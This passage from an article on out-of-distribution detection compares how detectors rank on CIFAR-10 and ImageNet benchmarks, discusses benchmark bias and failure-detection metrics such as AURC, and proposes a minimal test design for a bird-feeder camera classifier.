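A researcher can train a classifier on CIFAR-10 and find out the same day that a new detector doesn't work. A benchmark that meets all eight requirements would take far longer, so a quick first test is valuable if it correctly identifies which detectors to drop.

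The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a check. The table gives the average AUROC on near-OOD images, in per cent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 81.6 | 71.1 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 82.9 | 76.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 81.9 | 77.4 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 82.4 | 78.2 |
| GRAM | 58.7 | 67.7 | 61.7 |

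Across the 19 post-hoc detectors with results on all three benchmarks, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K is 0.28, which is not statistically significant. ASH ranks 16th of the 19 on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K, while nearest neighbours drops from first to 15th.

CIFAR-10 exposes some weak detectors, such as GRAM and a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance, which do badly on both datasets. But a modified version of GRAM was the best detector on ICONIC-444, and a researcher who dropped every detector that failed on CIFAR-10 would have discarded the best detectors on both ImageNet-1K and industrial images. CIFAR-10 is therefore useful for finding programming errors in a detector known to work there, but not for deciding which new ideas to abandon.

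Tests that need little compute can do better than this. The rank correlation between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K is 0.83, even though ImageNet-200 has a fifth of the classes and the researchers used a smaller network for it. High agreement is expected, because the two benchmarks share their unknown datasets and ImageNet-1K includes all of ImageNet-200's known classes. A small sample of the real task, such as 40 bird species instead of 200, is probably a better first test than a different small task.

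### Would researchers just tune to the harder test?

Researchers may tune their detectors to any popular benchmark, and hard benchmarks can be biased from the start. ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they misled a ResNet-50 that used the MSP. When Galil and colleagues tested their 525 classifiers on it, all the others did better than that ResNet-50, many by a wide margin. The benchmark had measured how closely a classifier resembled that network as well as how hard the images were. Choosing sibling classes from a biological or manufacturer's hierarchy avoids this bias, because no detector influences the choice.

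Tuning has had mixed effects. NegLabel's extra words worked well on ImageNet's unknowns but badly on MNIST, while Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant barely inflated results. Methods also show little sign so far of overfitting to the MixOE splits, where the best combination in 2026 was only 1 to 4 points ahead of MixOE itself. That could change if more researchers used those splits. Benchmark organisers could then draw new splits from time to time and keep some classes unpublished.

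### New classes or wrong answers?

A more basic objection is that detecting new classes is the wrong target. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers usually justify out-of-distribution detectors as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether they recognise unknown images. A bird classifier misleads its users just as badly when it confuses two sparrow species it was trained on as when it gives one of their names to a sparrow species missing from its training data.

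Jaeger and colleagues would instead test detectors on all sources of error, including new classes, image corruption, and new varieties of known classes. Their metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels four images, and only its third most confident answer is wrong. Accepting the one, two, three and then four most confident answers gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. If only the least confident answer were wrong, the AURC would be about 0.06.

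Researchers compared detectors from four fields on data that included tissue samples, wildlife camera photographs and corrupted CIFAR images. A simple softmax baseline performed best overall, which they take as evidence that evaluating each field's detectors separately has misdirected research.

They are right about any system that only needs to avoid wrong answers. In some applications, though, a new class calls for a different response than an ordinary mistake. An entomologist may send a possible new moth species for DNA analysis, but would only correct the label of a misidentified common one. If a detector flags both in the same way, the entomologist has to sort them.

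The two targets can also favour different detectors. In the experiments of Recalcati and colleagues, the MSP was the best of the detectors tested at finding misclassified known images, but not at detecting unknown ones. Jaeger and colleagues themselves leave out misclassified known images when they measure performance on new classes, so that the result reflects only the new classes. A benchmark can follow both practices by reporting AURC on a realistic mixture of images and FPR95 on the new classes. This takes almost no extra work, since both come from the same scores.

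### A minimal test for a bird classifier

Suppose a conservation group has photographs of 250 local species and wants a detector for cameras at bird feeders. The numbers below are suggestions, chosen to keep sampling errors tolerable.

| Part of the test | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Splits | Five, each with 200 known and 50 held-out species, so that every species is unknown once |
| Second level of granularity | The same photographs with families as classes, and whole families held out |
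| Known test images | 50 of each known species, or 10,000 per split |
| Unknown test images | 20 of each held-out species, plus squirrels, empty feeders and unrelated photographs |
| Grades, reported separately | Same genus as a known species; same family; other birds; other animals; no animal |
| Source | The same cameras for known and unknown species; known birds from new cameras as a separate test |
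| Labels | Two bird experts per image, who discard unclear cases and any with a known bird in the background |
| Tuning | Known images only, or unknown species from another region and other cameras |
| Pretraining | A list of the datasets and any held-out species in them; one network pretrained without bird pictures |
| Results | FPR95 and FPR99 for each grade, with the mean and the worst split; classification accuracy; AURC; the share of alarms that would be right if 1% of images were unknown |

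Only the unrelated photographs may come from another source, and their sole purpose is to catch detectors that fail on easy cases. The benchmark should include maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline, since it has beaten many newer detectors on held-out species.

With a within-class correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 images of held-out species in one split give about as much information as 208 independent images, so the standard error is up to 3.5 points. Over all five splits, it falls to about 1.5 points, or somewhat more because the five classifiers share most of their training species. This is precise enough to detect a 5-point difference between two detectors, but not to rank detectors that are one point apart. Results for same-genus species will be less precise because only some of the 250 held-out species have a close relative among the known ones.

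A group that wants to recommend the detector for other tasks would need to test it on at least one more domain, such as the wheat varieties in ICONIC-444, with some varieties held out.
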